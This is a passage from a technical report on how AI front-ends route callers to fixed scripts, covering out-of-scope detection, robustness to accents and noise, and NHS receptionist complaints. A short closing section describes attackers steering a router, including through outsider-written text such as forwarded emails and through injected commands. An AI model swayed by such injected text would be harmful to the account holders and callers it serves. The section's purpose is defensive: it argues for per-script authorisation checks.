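| Model, also given nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Fixed rules | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

With the best prompt, the model scored about 20 points lower than the rules. Almost all of the gap came from patients whose cancer had spread, for whom the order of the checks matters most. When Lu and colleagues checked only whether the choice fell in the right broader group of scenarios, the model that reasoned step by step matched the rules at 94.2%.

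The models in these tests had 7 to 8 billion parameters, very small by the standards of late 2026. Worked examples made routing much worse, which suggests that the model had trouble using a long prompt. Lu and colleagues used two far stronger models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the rules, but did not test them as routers. The 20-point gap may be a poor guide to how such models would handle the same nine scenarios.

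To test extraction, the researchers kept the rules the same and made their inputs worse. The full system, which had to work out the stage from the record, matched the reference in 67.0% of cases. Agreement was 65.3% without the stage calculator and 54.5% without a separate staging step. It fell to 24.7% when the rules received a free-text description of the patient and a stage that the model had guessed. The 42-point loss therefore came entirely from what the model passed to the rules. Some of it may reflect the format, since rules that expect fixed values will work poorly with free text even if the text is accurate.

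Many wrong facts did not change the path. The full system got the exact stage right in only 26.9% of cases, but it chose the reference scenario more than twice as often. The rules use broad categories, so a small error in measuring a tumour usually leaves it in the same scenario. Misroutes also did less harm than their number suggests. Replacing the rules with a model router, apparently the one that saw only the list of scenarios, reduced agreement with the clinician's treatment plan by 4.7 points when the system had the correct stage and by 3.2 points when it did not. Replacing a free-text description with typed fields raised plan agreement by 9.0 points on average. For these small models, the quality of the facts mattered more than whether the rules or a model chose the scenario.

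The remaining errors are harder to attribute. Even with the correct stage, the rules' output differed from the reference in 20.1% of cases. Some of the other facts were probably wrong, because the model had extracted them. A keyword program had inferred each reference scenario from the clinician's plan, and a clinician may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline. The rules may also contain errors, since the researchers checked them against the guidelines but had no independent clinicians validate them.

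On another set of cases, called MEGA-CDP, MedDEx reached the right conclusion 96.3% of the time with one of its models, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the same model. But the researchers had compiled the rules from the same decision trees that defined the correct answers, so an answer that repeated a mistake in the guideline would have counted as correct. On a third set, MedGUIDE, where several options often remained after the rules had run, the two approaches were nearly level at 69.7% and 69.4%.

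None of these tests measures whether a model can choose the right guideline. Each MEGA-CDP case comes with its guideline, and every patient in the lung cancer set has lung cancer. Other systems leave this choice to a model. Lu and colleagues cite AgentMD, which uses clinical calculators to predict risk, and CDR-Agent, which selects and runs decision rules for emergency care. In such a system, either a wrong calculator or a wrong blood pressure can produce a believable score, so a test that checks only the final answer doesn't show which one needs fixing.

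### When patients supply the facts

MedDEx had the advantage of records that clinicians had already written, whereas callers on a phone line may not know the facts. In the study of severe strokes, 45% of callers could not say when the symptoms had begun, and dispatchers were less likely to use the stroke code in those cases. Only 28% of callers mentioned stroke themselves. Dispatchers were far more likely to choose the stroke code when they heard about a drooping face or a weak arm, so the choice of protocol depended heavily on which symptoms came up.

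Symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that advise people how urgently they need care, depend even more on the user. In *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) note that most of these tools cannot examine the patient or see a medical history, and rely only on what the user enters. In the studies they reviewed, the tools gave the right advice about half the time on average, but individual products ranged from 22% to 72%. One evaluation found that the tools missed 40% of emergencies. Some of the review's authors worked for companies that sell digital health tools, though these figures are unfavorable to such products.

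Most of these studies used written cases that already listed the relevant symptoms. They therefore measure how well a tool handles good information and leave out most of the mistakes that a frightened or confused user would make. The error rates also predate current language models, which can understand a much wider range of descriptions, though that doesn't reveal symptoms the user never mentioned.

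A list of typed fields could help here by showing which facts are still missing. MedDEx works from a finished record and uses defaults when certain values are absent. A phone system could ask the caller for them instead, even when the router has classified the request with high confidence.

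## How well can a system tell that no script fits?

When a caller wants something that none of the scripts covers, the router should decline. With a suitable method, current systems can catch nearly all requests that have nothing to do with their scripts. Near misses, which resemble a supported request but are for something else, are harder to catch. In published tests, systems caught from about 40% to 99% of near misses, depending on the method, the intents and how many supported requests the system also rejected.

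### Why a classifier always picks something

The clinic's router can choose from only five intents, so a caller who asks where to park gets one of the five scripts. More training on supported requests doesn't change this, because it includes no examples that the router should decline.

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained a classifier on 75 intents and then gave it requests for 75 others. It was right 96.8% of the time on the intents it was trained on but 0% on the new ones, because it had no labels for them and no way to refuse.

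### Ways to let it refuse

The simplest method is to refuse when the top probability is low. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to intent $y$ for request $x$, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, write the score as

$$d(x) = 1 - \max_y p_y(x)$$

and the system refuses when $d(x)$ is at least a threshold $\theta$. This needs no examples of out-of-scope requests. But *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which proposed the method as a baseline, warns that the top probability is a misleading measure of confidence when viewed on its own.

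A high probability doesn't show that a script fits, partly because probabilities measure only how the intents compare with one another. Suppose "I need more tablets" gets raw scores of 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 for five intents, and a question about parking gets −1, −2, −4, −4 and −4. The parking question scores lower on every intent, but the gaps between the scores are the same, so the top probability is 0.66 both times.

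Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the raw score for intent $i$, and $T$ is a constant that is often set to 1. The system refuses when $-E(x)$ is at or below a threshold. In the example, $-E(x)$ is 3.42 for the tablets and −0.58 for the parking, so a threshold of 1 would separate them. Liu and colleagues tested the score on images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the energy score wrongly accepted 33% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 51% when the top probability was used as the score.

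A third method measures how far a request lies from the training examples. The system compares the request's embedding $\psi(x)$ with the average embedding $\mu_c$ of the examples for each intent $c$:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\psi(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\psi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance uses the matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely examples usually spread around their own average, so a given gap counts for more in a direction where they vary little. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that this distance performs poorly when there are few examples per intent, and proposes a corrected estimate of $\Sigma$. The standard version of RoBERTa, a widely used encoder, represents a sentence by 768 numbers. Five examples for each of 150 intents make only 750 sentences, so the ordinary estimate of $\Sigma$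 has no inverse, which the distance requires.

Developers can also add an explicit "none of these" class, which gets a raw score and a probability like any other intent. The system refuses a request when this class scores highest. The classifier has to learn the class from examples, so developers need to collect suitable out-of-scope requests.

Finally, a developer can use a language model to check whether any script fits. The prompt can include "none of these" in the list of intents, or a separate question about whether the request belongs with the supported ones. This requires no training, but the model needs information about what each script covers.

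### CLINC150 and the gap it revealed

Much of the research uses CLINC150, a dataset Larson and colleagues published in 2019. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in 10 domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Paid online workers wrote all of them. Some of the out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write for a supported intent, and others were responses to prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the responses to those prompts were out of scope. Typical out-of-scope requests are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", which a user might reasonably expect an assistant to handle.

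| System and method | Accuracy on supported requests | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, "none" class with 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, "none" class with 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT, threshold on top probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Dialogflow, "none" class with 100 examples | 91.7% | 14.0% |
| Dialogflow, threshold | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Rasa, "none" class with 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

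BERT, the strongest language encoder that Larson and colleagues tested, still accepted about half of the requests it should have refused. A developer who measured only its accuracy on supported requests would have thought it nearly perfect. Adding 150 out-of-scope examples helped every system they tried. Using a separate classifier to sort requests into supported and unsupported before choosing an intent did not make the systems as accurate on unsupported requests as on supported ones.

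Part of the gap probably came from where the researchers set the threshold. They chose the value that scored best across all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. Only 100 of the 3,100 requests they used to choose it were out of scope, so wrongly accepting those requests had little effect on the score. Podolskiy and colleagues later tested a top-probability threshold with RoBERTa on the same dataset. When set to accept 95% of supported requests, it caught 87.5% of the out-of-scope ones.

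### Moving the threshold

Podolskiy and colleagues report results at two thresholds. The lenient one accepts 95% of supported requests, and the strict one catches 95% of unsupported requests. We can use these results to work out the trade-off for a phone line with the same error rates that takes 10,000 calls, of which 9,000 are supported and 1,000 are not.

| Score and threshold | Needless fallbacks | False acceptances |
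|---|---|---|
| Top probability, lenient | 450 | 125 |
| Top probability, strict | 1,044 | 50 |
| Mahalanobis distance, lenient | 450 | 73 |
| Mahalanobis distance, strict | 612 | 50 |

With the top probability, moving to the strict threshold prevents 75 false acceptances but causes 594 more needless fallbacks, about eight for each one prevented. If a needless transfer to a receptionist does 1 unit of harm, the change is worthwhile only when an average false acceptance does more than about eight. If 2,000 of the 10,000 calls were unsupported, the ratio would fall to about three and a half to one, so the best threshold depends on how often callers ask for things the clinic doesn't offer.

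A better score reduces the trade-off between accepting unsupported calls and rejecting supported ones. At the lenient threshold, using the Mahalanobis distance instead of the top probability lets through 52 fewer unsupported calls without turning away any more supported ones.

Refusing requests does slightly less harm than the table shows, because some of the supported requests that fall below the threshold would otherwise have gone to the wrong script.

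A developer can find the lenient threshold using supported requests alone and, under certain assumptions, can guarantee a limit on needless fallbacks. Finding the strict threshold requires a sample of unsupported requests that resembles the ones callers will make.

### Why near misses are harder

A question about parking has little in common with a request for more tablets. But "Is ibuprofen safe with my tablets?" has the same topic as that request and several of the same words, and differs only in what the caller wants done. An encoder that groups sentences by topic will put the ibuprofen question and the request close together.

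Podolskiy and colleagues' system wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as a match for CLINC150's intent for sending text messages. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which uses a language model's internal activity to detect out-of-scope requests, attributes the difficulty of detecting them to different intents sharing large parts of their activation patterns.

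Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared several scores for detecting unsupported inputs, computed from the internal states and outputs of Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. Their main measure is the chance that a random unsupported input looks more foreign than a random supported one, so guessing would give 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.99 when the unsupported text was unrelated to the supported inputs. It scored 0.80 and 0.86 on two tests with neighbouring domains from CLINC150, and 0.67 on Banking77, a set of 77 closely related banking intents, about half of which were treated as unsupported.

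The top probability scored 0.64 on unrelated text in one test, about 0.9 on the CLINC150 domains, and 0.47 on Banking77, which is slightly worse than guessing. The energy score performed almost the same as the top probability on CLINC150, so its advantage on images may not carry over to intents.

Li and colleagues also trained a simple detector on the model's internal states, using both supported and unsupported inputs. It scored 0.96 on Banking77, so the internal states did contain information that separated most near misses, but the detector needed unsupported examples to find it. Even then, catching 95% of the unsupported requests meant refusing 18% of the supported ones.

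With near misses, the correct answer can also depend on what the script can do. "Cancel my tablets" is in scope if the prescription script can cancel orders, but out of scope if it can only place them. General knowledge of language isn't enough to determine this, which is a good reason to describe in the prompt what each script can and cannot do.

### Results with language models

Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on near misses. They treated half of each dataset's intents as supported and requests for the other half as out of scope. Three of their six datasets came from real banking, insurance and telecoms systems. They compared GPT-4o with a small trained classifier that refused whenever its top probability was below 0.9. They also tried a hybrid in which this classifier proposed one intent and GPT-4o confirmed or rejected it.

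In each cell below, the first figure is the share of out-of-scope requests caught, and the second is the F1 score on supported requests.

| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | Real insurance requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 42.5 / 92.7 | 56.0 / 95.9 | 85.6 / 72.3 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 66.0 / 77.2 | 82.9 / 88.5 | 80.7 / 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, up to 10 examples per intent | 54.9 / 90.6 | 87.1 / 94.8 | 70.7 / 91.1 |
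| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 62.7 / 93.0 | 96.8 / 95.8 | 79.8 / 86.4 |
| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 84.0 / 89.7 | 99.4 / 90.5 | 85.6 / 82.3 |

The hybrids did best overall on CLINC150 and Banking77, probably because checking one proposed intent is easier than choosing among dozens. On the insurance data, the plain classifier caught as many out-of-scope requests as the sceptical hybrid, but its score on supported requests was the worst in the column. It had only about five training examples per intent, so its probabilities were probably low for many requests, both supported and out-of-scope.

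Changing the wording of the prompt had much the same effect as changing a threshold. On Banking77, switching the hybrid's prompt from balanced to sceptical raised the share of unsupported requests caught by 21 points and lowered the F1 score on supported requests by about 3. *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026, Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences) reports a similar trade-off in four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, which were given a few examples per intent. Asking directly whether a request was an outlier caught more of the unknown requests, while asking the model to choose an intent, and to answer "unknown" if unsure, produced fewer false alarms.

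Grote and colleagues also compared the language models, using the "unknown if unsure" prompt, with three older kinds of classifier. By majority vote, the language models caught 42% of unknown requests and the older classifiers caught 38%, but they often caught different ones. Both groups missed the same 39.4%, so a system that refused whenever either group did would catch about 61%. It would also refuse at most 15.4% of supported requests, the share on which at least one group was wrong.

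Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, used a language model only where the classifier seemed unreliable. A small classifier picks an intent, and a second program measures how poorly the request matches patterns in the training data. If this measure exceeds a threshold, the request $u$ goes to a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model chooses between the classifier's three most likely intents and "out of scope":

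$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \{y_1,\, y_2,\, y_3,\, \text{out of scope}\}} P(y \mid u)$$

One method trains a model to refuse out-of-scope requests without collecting any. For each supported request, it creates one example that includes the correct intent among the choices and another that omits it, with "out of scope" as the answer. This is an easy way to create near misses, but it also teaches the model to refuse a supported request if the classifier ranks the correct intent only fourth and so leaves it out of the choices.

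The researchers tested the method on 6,492 requests from a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When every request went to the language model, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests the model caught from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the requests it refused were ones the system could have handled. These results are much weaker than the hybrids' 97 to 99% on CLINC150, although the model was much smaller than GPT-4o. Sending only the uncertain requests to the model gave nearly the same overall score as sending all of them. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) also reports that passing a classifier's output to a language model improved results in conversations between several people.

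Rodrigues and Vas include a newer commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in their comparison. Given only the names of CLINC150's intents, Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a trained RoBERTa classifier. Claude was less accurate on supported requests, at 89.2% compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa, though Rodrigues and Vas call the two comparable.

The published figures imply that Claude misrouted about 470 of the 5,500 test requests and RoBERTa about 590, counting both wrong intents and false acceptances. Claude did better partly because 18% of the test requests were out of scope. It sent about 7% of supported requests to the wrong intent, compared with 4% for RoBERTa. If fewer than about 11% of requests were out of scope, RoBERTa would misroute fewer in total. Claude could therefore misroute more calls than RoBERTa at a clinic whose callers nearly always want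 one of its five scripts, even though Claude is better at refusing out-of-scope requests.

Haiku is a small model, and earlier progress suggests that the much stronger models available by late 2026 would do better. Sali and Toraman compare their F1 score of 71.6 for detecting out-of-scope requests on Banking77 with 33.8 for the older GPT-3.5 in another group's test, though the prompts and the division of intents differed. Model size mattered less in the hybrid design. On CLINC150, with only intent names in the prompt, GPT-4o detected 81% of out-of-scope requests, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B detected about 55%. All three detected 95 to 97% when used as checkers in the balanced hybrid.

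### More intents and broader intents

Adding intents gives an unsupported request more chances to resemble one of them. Sali and Toraman kept the same out-of-scope requests and increased the number of supported intents. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o detected 91% of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 when there were 37 intents and 78% when there were 112. On the insurance data, its detection rate fell from 88% with 17 intents to 64% with 51. The balanced hybrid's detection rate fell by only 3 points on CLINC150 and 6 on the insurance data.

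Arora and colleagues varied both the number of intents and their breadth. They started with 20 narrow intents under two parent topics and merged up to five from the same topic to make broader ones. Language models became worse at recognising out-of-scope requests as the intents became broader or more numerous, and their performance fell more than a small trained classifier's. The language models' accuracy on supported requests barely changed with breadth, so a test with only supported requests would not have revealed the problem.

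At the clinic, an intent called "medicines" would tend to match questions about side effects, although the script only takes repeat orders. "Order a repeat prescription" would be a safer name. But splitting a broad intent into several narrow ones lengthens the list, which also makes it harder for the system to refuse requests that fit no script. The hybrid design reduces this conflict because the language model checks one narrow intent at a time.

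### When refusal can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper from 2022, asked whether any algorithm could learn to refuse from supported examples alone. They define the risk of a rule $h$ as

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\, R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its average loss on supported requests, $R^{\text{out}}$ is its average loss on unsupported ones, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the unsupported ones. Refusal is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule as the number of training examples grows. It must do so for every situation in a given class, without seeing any unsupported examples.

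For this to be possible, the best rules must satisfy

$$\min_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Strictly, each minimum should be a greatest lower bound. The condition means that serving supported callers as well as possible must not conflict with refusing unsupported ones as well as possible.

Ambiguous requests violate this condition. Suppose some callers who say "Can you sort out my tablets?" want a repeat order, which the clinic supports, and others want a doctor to review their doses, which it doesn't. Always accepting can give no loss on the first group, and always refusing gives no loss on the second, so both minimums on the right are zero. But any single rule has to accept or refuse the sentence for both groups, so the left side is greater than zero. The best choice depends on how many callers want a review, and the supported examples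 contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues prove that it can be impossible to learn when to refuse, even when no request could be both supported and unsupported. The proof covers sets of rules that have limited complexity, can accept infinitely many inputs, and include at least one rule that refuses any given input. Intuitively, a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an unsupported request could fall in any of them.

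They also prove that refusal is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs, supported and unsupported requests never overlap, and the set of available rules is rich enough. Messages of limited length form a finite set, so a phone line could in principle meet the first requirement. But the number of possible messages is astronomically large, and the theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. They prove a second result for cases where only finitely many distributions of supported requests are possible. Refusal is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution and any margin, however small, a single rule comes within that margin of the best available performance on both supported and unsupported requests, whichever unsupported requests appear.

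Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that such theory is too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that generally lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. The impossibility theorems therefore rule out a method that works for every set of intents and every kind of unsupported request, as Fang and colleagues also conclude, but they don't mean that a clinic's router must fail.

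### Requests nobody anticipated

A benchmark's out-of-scope requests are limited to those somebody thought of or collected. Sali and Toraman, like Grote and colleagues, made theirs by withholding intents that a dataset's designers had already defined. Larson and colleagues collected supported and out-of-scope requests using similar workers and tasks, then used some of the out-of-scope requests to train the "none" class or set the threshold. A system that does well on the remaining out-of-scope requests has learned to refuse requests similar to the ones used for training or setting the threshold.

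The labels can also be wrong. Podolskiy and colleagues found "give me the weather forecast for today" marked as out of scope in CLINC150, although the dataset has a weather intent. Grote and colleagues add that public datasets may be in language models' training data, which would inflate the models' scores.

To see what happens when the requests change, Arora and colleagues gave seven language models examples from a deployed shopping assistant, then tested them on other queries to the assistant and on questions from a shopping forum. Both test sets used the same intents.

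| Model | Out-of-scope queries to the assistant caught | Out-of-scope forum questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 62% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | 33% | 23% |

The three other language models identified between 0% and 4% of the out-of-scope forum questions. Claude 3 Haiku had identified 96% of the out-of-scope queries in a different dataset, from a shopping assistant with eight intents. The forum percentages are imprecise because only 56 questions were out of scope, and these models are several generations old. Still, the shopping result would have been a very poor guide to performance on the forum.

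A fallback log does not record false acceptances of this kind, so finding them after launch requires reading a sample of the requests the system accepted.

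## What happens when speech is accented, impaired, reworded or manipulated?

Two callers can want the same thing and express it differently because of an accent, a change of word order or a typing slip. A router is robust to the difference if both requests reach the same workflow. Suppose it picks the workflow with the highest raw score, and rewording a request raises or lowers each score by at most $\epsilon$. The choice can't change as long as

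$$s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}} > 2\epsilon$$

because the leader loses at most $\epsilon$ and the runner-up gains at most $\epsilon$. In the earlier example of the caller with a tight chest, repeat prescriptions scored 3 and emergencies scored 2. A shift of just over half a unit in each score could therefore send the call to the emergency script. Other requests are much further from a boundary, so even a badly garbled version reaches the right script.

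A request can also cross from its workflow into the fallback, which leads to a repeated question or a transfer, while one that crosses into another workflow may become a silent misroute.

### The AI receptionist in South Yorkshire

Some doctors' surgeries in South Yorkshire use Emma, an AI receptionist made by QuantumLoopAI. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman recovering from a stroke who could not make Emma understand her. The stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side, so she could hold the handset with only one hand. She needed the speakerphone, but Emma asked her not to use it. After several attempts to book an appointment, she moved to another practice. The surgery later withdrew the system, though the article doesn't say that her case was the reason.

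Kym Gleeson, manager of the local patient watchdog Healthwatch Rotherham, told the BBC that Emma can't always understand what people with a broad Yorkshire accent are asking about (Landymore, 2026, *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*). Trouble with accents is the most common complaint in Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026). Emma failed to understand one patient's answers in four calls, and at one surgery it could not process a patient's postcode.

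Neither watchdog gives an error rate, and Healthwatch Doncaster points out that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. QuantumLoopAI responds in Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) that it trained Emma on a wide range of accents, that Emma transfers any call it cannot understand, and that more than 90% of callers notice better service.

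The reports describe failures of recognition and access. Most of the complaints are about requests that ended in the fallback, where Emma asked callers to repeat or spell their answers until some gave up. None of the reports shows that Emma sent a patient to the wrong clinical service. Emma asks why the patient is calling, asks some follow-up questions and sends the surgery a written request, and a member of staff then decides what to do.

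One call came closer to a routing failure. A woman in serious pain needed a same-day appointment and rang after an app offered her one a week away. Emma kept repeating itself and could not understand her. She explained her symptoms, was advised to go to A&E (the hospital emergency department), and hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster doesn't say whether the advice was wrong. The surgery counts the call as answered, so its figures would not show a misroute if there was one.

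At a surgery in west London, Emma's main problem was extracting details from what patients said. Rory Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* that it transcribed the first name Peter as "Pizza". If a patient said only "I need medication", Emma did not ask which one, so the request reached the right inbox but staff had to contact the patient to find out. This surgery also decided to stop using Emma.

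Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did* (2026) includes a family's report that an Urdu speaker could not get past Emma to a receptionist. When her spouse tried, Emma replied that it knew the caller spoke Urdu but could currently speak only English. The supplier says that Emma supports 17 other languages and that anyone can ask for a member of staff. Both accounts may be true, because each surgery controls the language settings and how many times a caller must ask for a person.

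Human receptionists can also deter callers. In an account from Stamma, a British charity for people who stammer, a caller with a speech impediment heard laughter at the other end and hung up. Although their health was getting worse, the caller took two weeks to visit a walk-in clinic instead.

### How far accuracy falls

Several experiments have compared routers on easier and harder versions of the same requests. Rodrigues and Vas added noise to computer-generated speech. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) compared Standard German with Bavarian, a related dialect. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) added random typos to written requests.

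| Change | Router | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud noise | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| Loud noise | Classifier based on word frequencies | 92.5% | 80.0% |
| Bavarian | Text classifiers reading a transcript (average of four) | 80.8% | 61.4% |
| Bavarian | Classifier working directly on the audio | 82.7% | 72.5% |
| Typing errors | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 60.1% |
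| Typing errors | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 61.1% |

In the noise test, the recogniser got about 29% of the words wrong at the loudest noise level. Claude lost about half as much accuracy as the word-frequency classifier, perhaps because it could guess the meaning from the words the recogniser got right. But the test used only 120 requests in one synthetic voice, so it doesn't show how either router would handle accents.

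The dialect test is more relevant to South Yorkshire. The same person read both versions under the same recording conditions, so the 19-point drop reflects the dialect and not the speaker. In the Bavarian transcripts, 67% of the words differed from the Standard German text, compared with 8% in the German transcripts. Routing was less affected than these error rates suggest because the transcripts often kept the words that revealed the intent. The classifier that did not use a transcript lost only 10 points.

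Blaschke and colleagues trained all these classifiers on Standard German and did not test large language models, which might do better. Still, an average can hide a problem like this. If one caller in 20 spoke Bavarian, overall accuracy with the transcript would fall only from 80.8% to 79.8%, but those callers' requests would be misclassified twice as often as everyone else's.

Accuracy on clean text also poorly predicts accuracy on text with errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct led the Qwen2.5 model by nine points on the original requests, but trailed it by one point when the requests contained typing errors. Across the 28 models that did reasonably well on the originals, typing errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points, while swapping neighbouring words lowered it by about 2 points on average. Ganesh and colleagues used a single random set of errors and models with at most 9 billion parameters.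 On general tasks, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing and spacing errors lowered scores by several points even for the largest models it tested.

A system could avoid some misrouting by abstaining when a garbled request leaves it unsure, but this requires reliable confidence scores. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tested six models on French text, found that heavier editing made the models' answers and probabilities less reliable. Larger models kept more of their accuracy, but their probabilities were not consistently better. Recalibrating the probabilities on unedited text also improved them on edited text, so a developer can fix part of the problem without collecting examples of every possible error.

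Rewording a request can reduce accuracy too. The published totals from Rojas-Galeano's phone-menu test imply that the model routed paraphrases 3 to 6 points less accurately than the original requests, depending on the menu format. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that indirect wording and dialect made email assistants less successful even when they had retrieved the right evidence. Its dialect versions were a deliberate worst case, with as many dialect features as speakers are known to use.

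### Where the altered requests go

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which boundary the requests crossed. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (Fela and Mowlaee, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Fela and Mowlaee altered the sound of 2,974 recordings of spoken commands and had a language model choose among 77 intents each time.

Adding background noise changed the chosen intent for 13.5% of recordings. In 6.0% of all recordings a right choice became wrong, in 1.8% a wrong choice became right, and in the rest one wrong choice replaced another. Accuracy therefore fell by only about 4 percentage points. The recordings were already difficult, as the recogniser got about half the words wrong without added noise.

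Suppressing background noise made intent recognition worse. One noise suppressor raised a standard score for perceived audio quality, but changed the recognized intent for 31.8% of recordings and turned 18.9% from right to wrong. After suppression, "Book me a train ticket" became "We're free to go", which is fluent but unrelated to the request.

Nearly half of the suppressor's 562 new errors went to two catch-all intents, one for greetings and one for odd remarks. A phone line could ask again when it detects these intents, which would turn many of the errors into needless fallbacks. If it sent them to a general script instead, it might repeat the problem with catch-all protocols in medical dispatch. The remaining errors went to other intents, where the chosen intent would not reveal the mistake. Audio-quality scores would not help much either, because none of the six that Fela and Mowlaee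 tested reliably identified the recordings that would produce errors.

Echo had the largest effect, changing the intent the model assigned to 83.6% of recordings. The recogniser transcribed the louder voice from the loudspeaker, so the model classified what somebody else had said. Echo cancellation reduced the figure to 40.4%. Echo may be why Emma asks callers not to use a speakerphone, although none of the reports gives the reason.

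### Several requests in one sentence

A caller who mentions a tight chest and tablets in one sentence gives the router two intents to find. The survey *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025) explains that older models usually compress the whole sentence into one representation, which makes it hard to separate intents that occur together. *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the number of intents in a sentence rose from one to three, both for its own model and for the two others it tested this way.

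In the same paper, a model from 2018 found the right intents in 94.6% of the sentences in one test set, but got both the intents and all the details right in only 55.4%. So in 88% of the sentences it got wrong, only the details were wrong. On a second set, where the intents were harder to identify, the share was 44%. The balance between the two kinds of error therefore depends on how similar the intents are and how many details each sentence contains.

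### Steering a router on purpose

According to Cellan-Jones, patients at the west London surgery learned how to make Emma pass them to a receptionist. As more of them did so, the phone queues built up again. These patients got to talk to a person, which the system already offered, but they made other callers wait longer.

Someone might manipulate a request to get a refund they are not owed, control of another person's account, or a faster ambulance response than they need. The attacker may be someone other than the caller. If a front-end reads text that outsiders can write, such as a forwarded email, that text can influence the route.

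A low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for a wording that triggers a rare mistake and then use it repeatedly. Ordinary callers run into such mistakes by chance.

Fixed logic does limit the gain to what the scripts on the menu can do. Let $A_j$ be the set of facts that script $j$ will accept from a particular person, and let $g_j(a)$ be what that person gains when the script runs with facts $a$. The most they can gain from one completed script is

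$$G = \max_j \max_{a \in A_j} g_j(a)$$

This assumes that the attacker can reach any script, and asking for one is often enough. The router's accuracy isn't in the formula, so a better router would not lower the limit. Removing a dangerous script would lower it, as would making scripts stricter about the facts they accept.

The limit also depends on the code around the menu. Even when the list of scripts is fixed, callers can supply their own names, amounts and addresses. If a script passes one of these values to a program that treats it as a command, an attacker is no longer confined to the menu. In Fonseca and colleagues' study, a line break caused this kind of failure by carrying a second command past the connecting layer.

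Even a perfectly enforced menu offers little protection when an attacker targets a legitimate workflow. If a fraudster plainly asks for a refund and gives someone else's order number, the front-end is correct to choose the refund script and record that number. If the script then pays without checking who is asking, that is a rule error, which better routing would not have prevented.

Each script therefore needs its own authorisation check, which runs after routing and before any action that matters. The check should establish who is asking, whether they may take that action on that account, and whether the amount is within a set limit. It should rely on records the caller cannot alter, never on the route the call took. If the account-change script relies on an earlier script to verify callers, any misroute, accidental or deliberate, can skip the verification. Scripts can also be more dangerous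 in combination. A change of address may do little harm alone, but a replacement card sent to the new address could do a lot, so the card script should check for recent changes.

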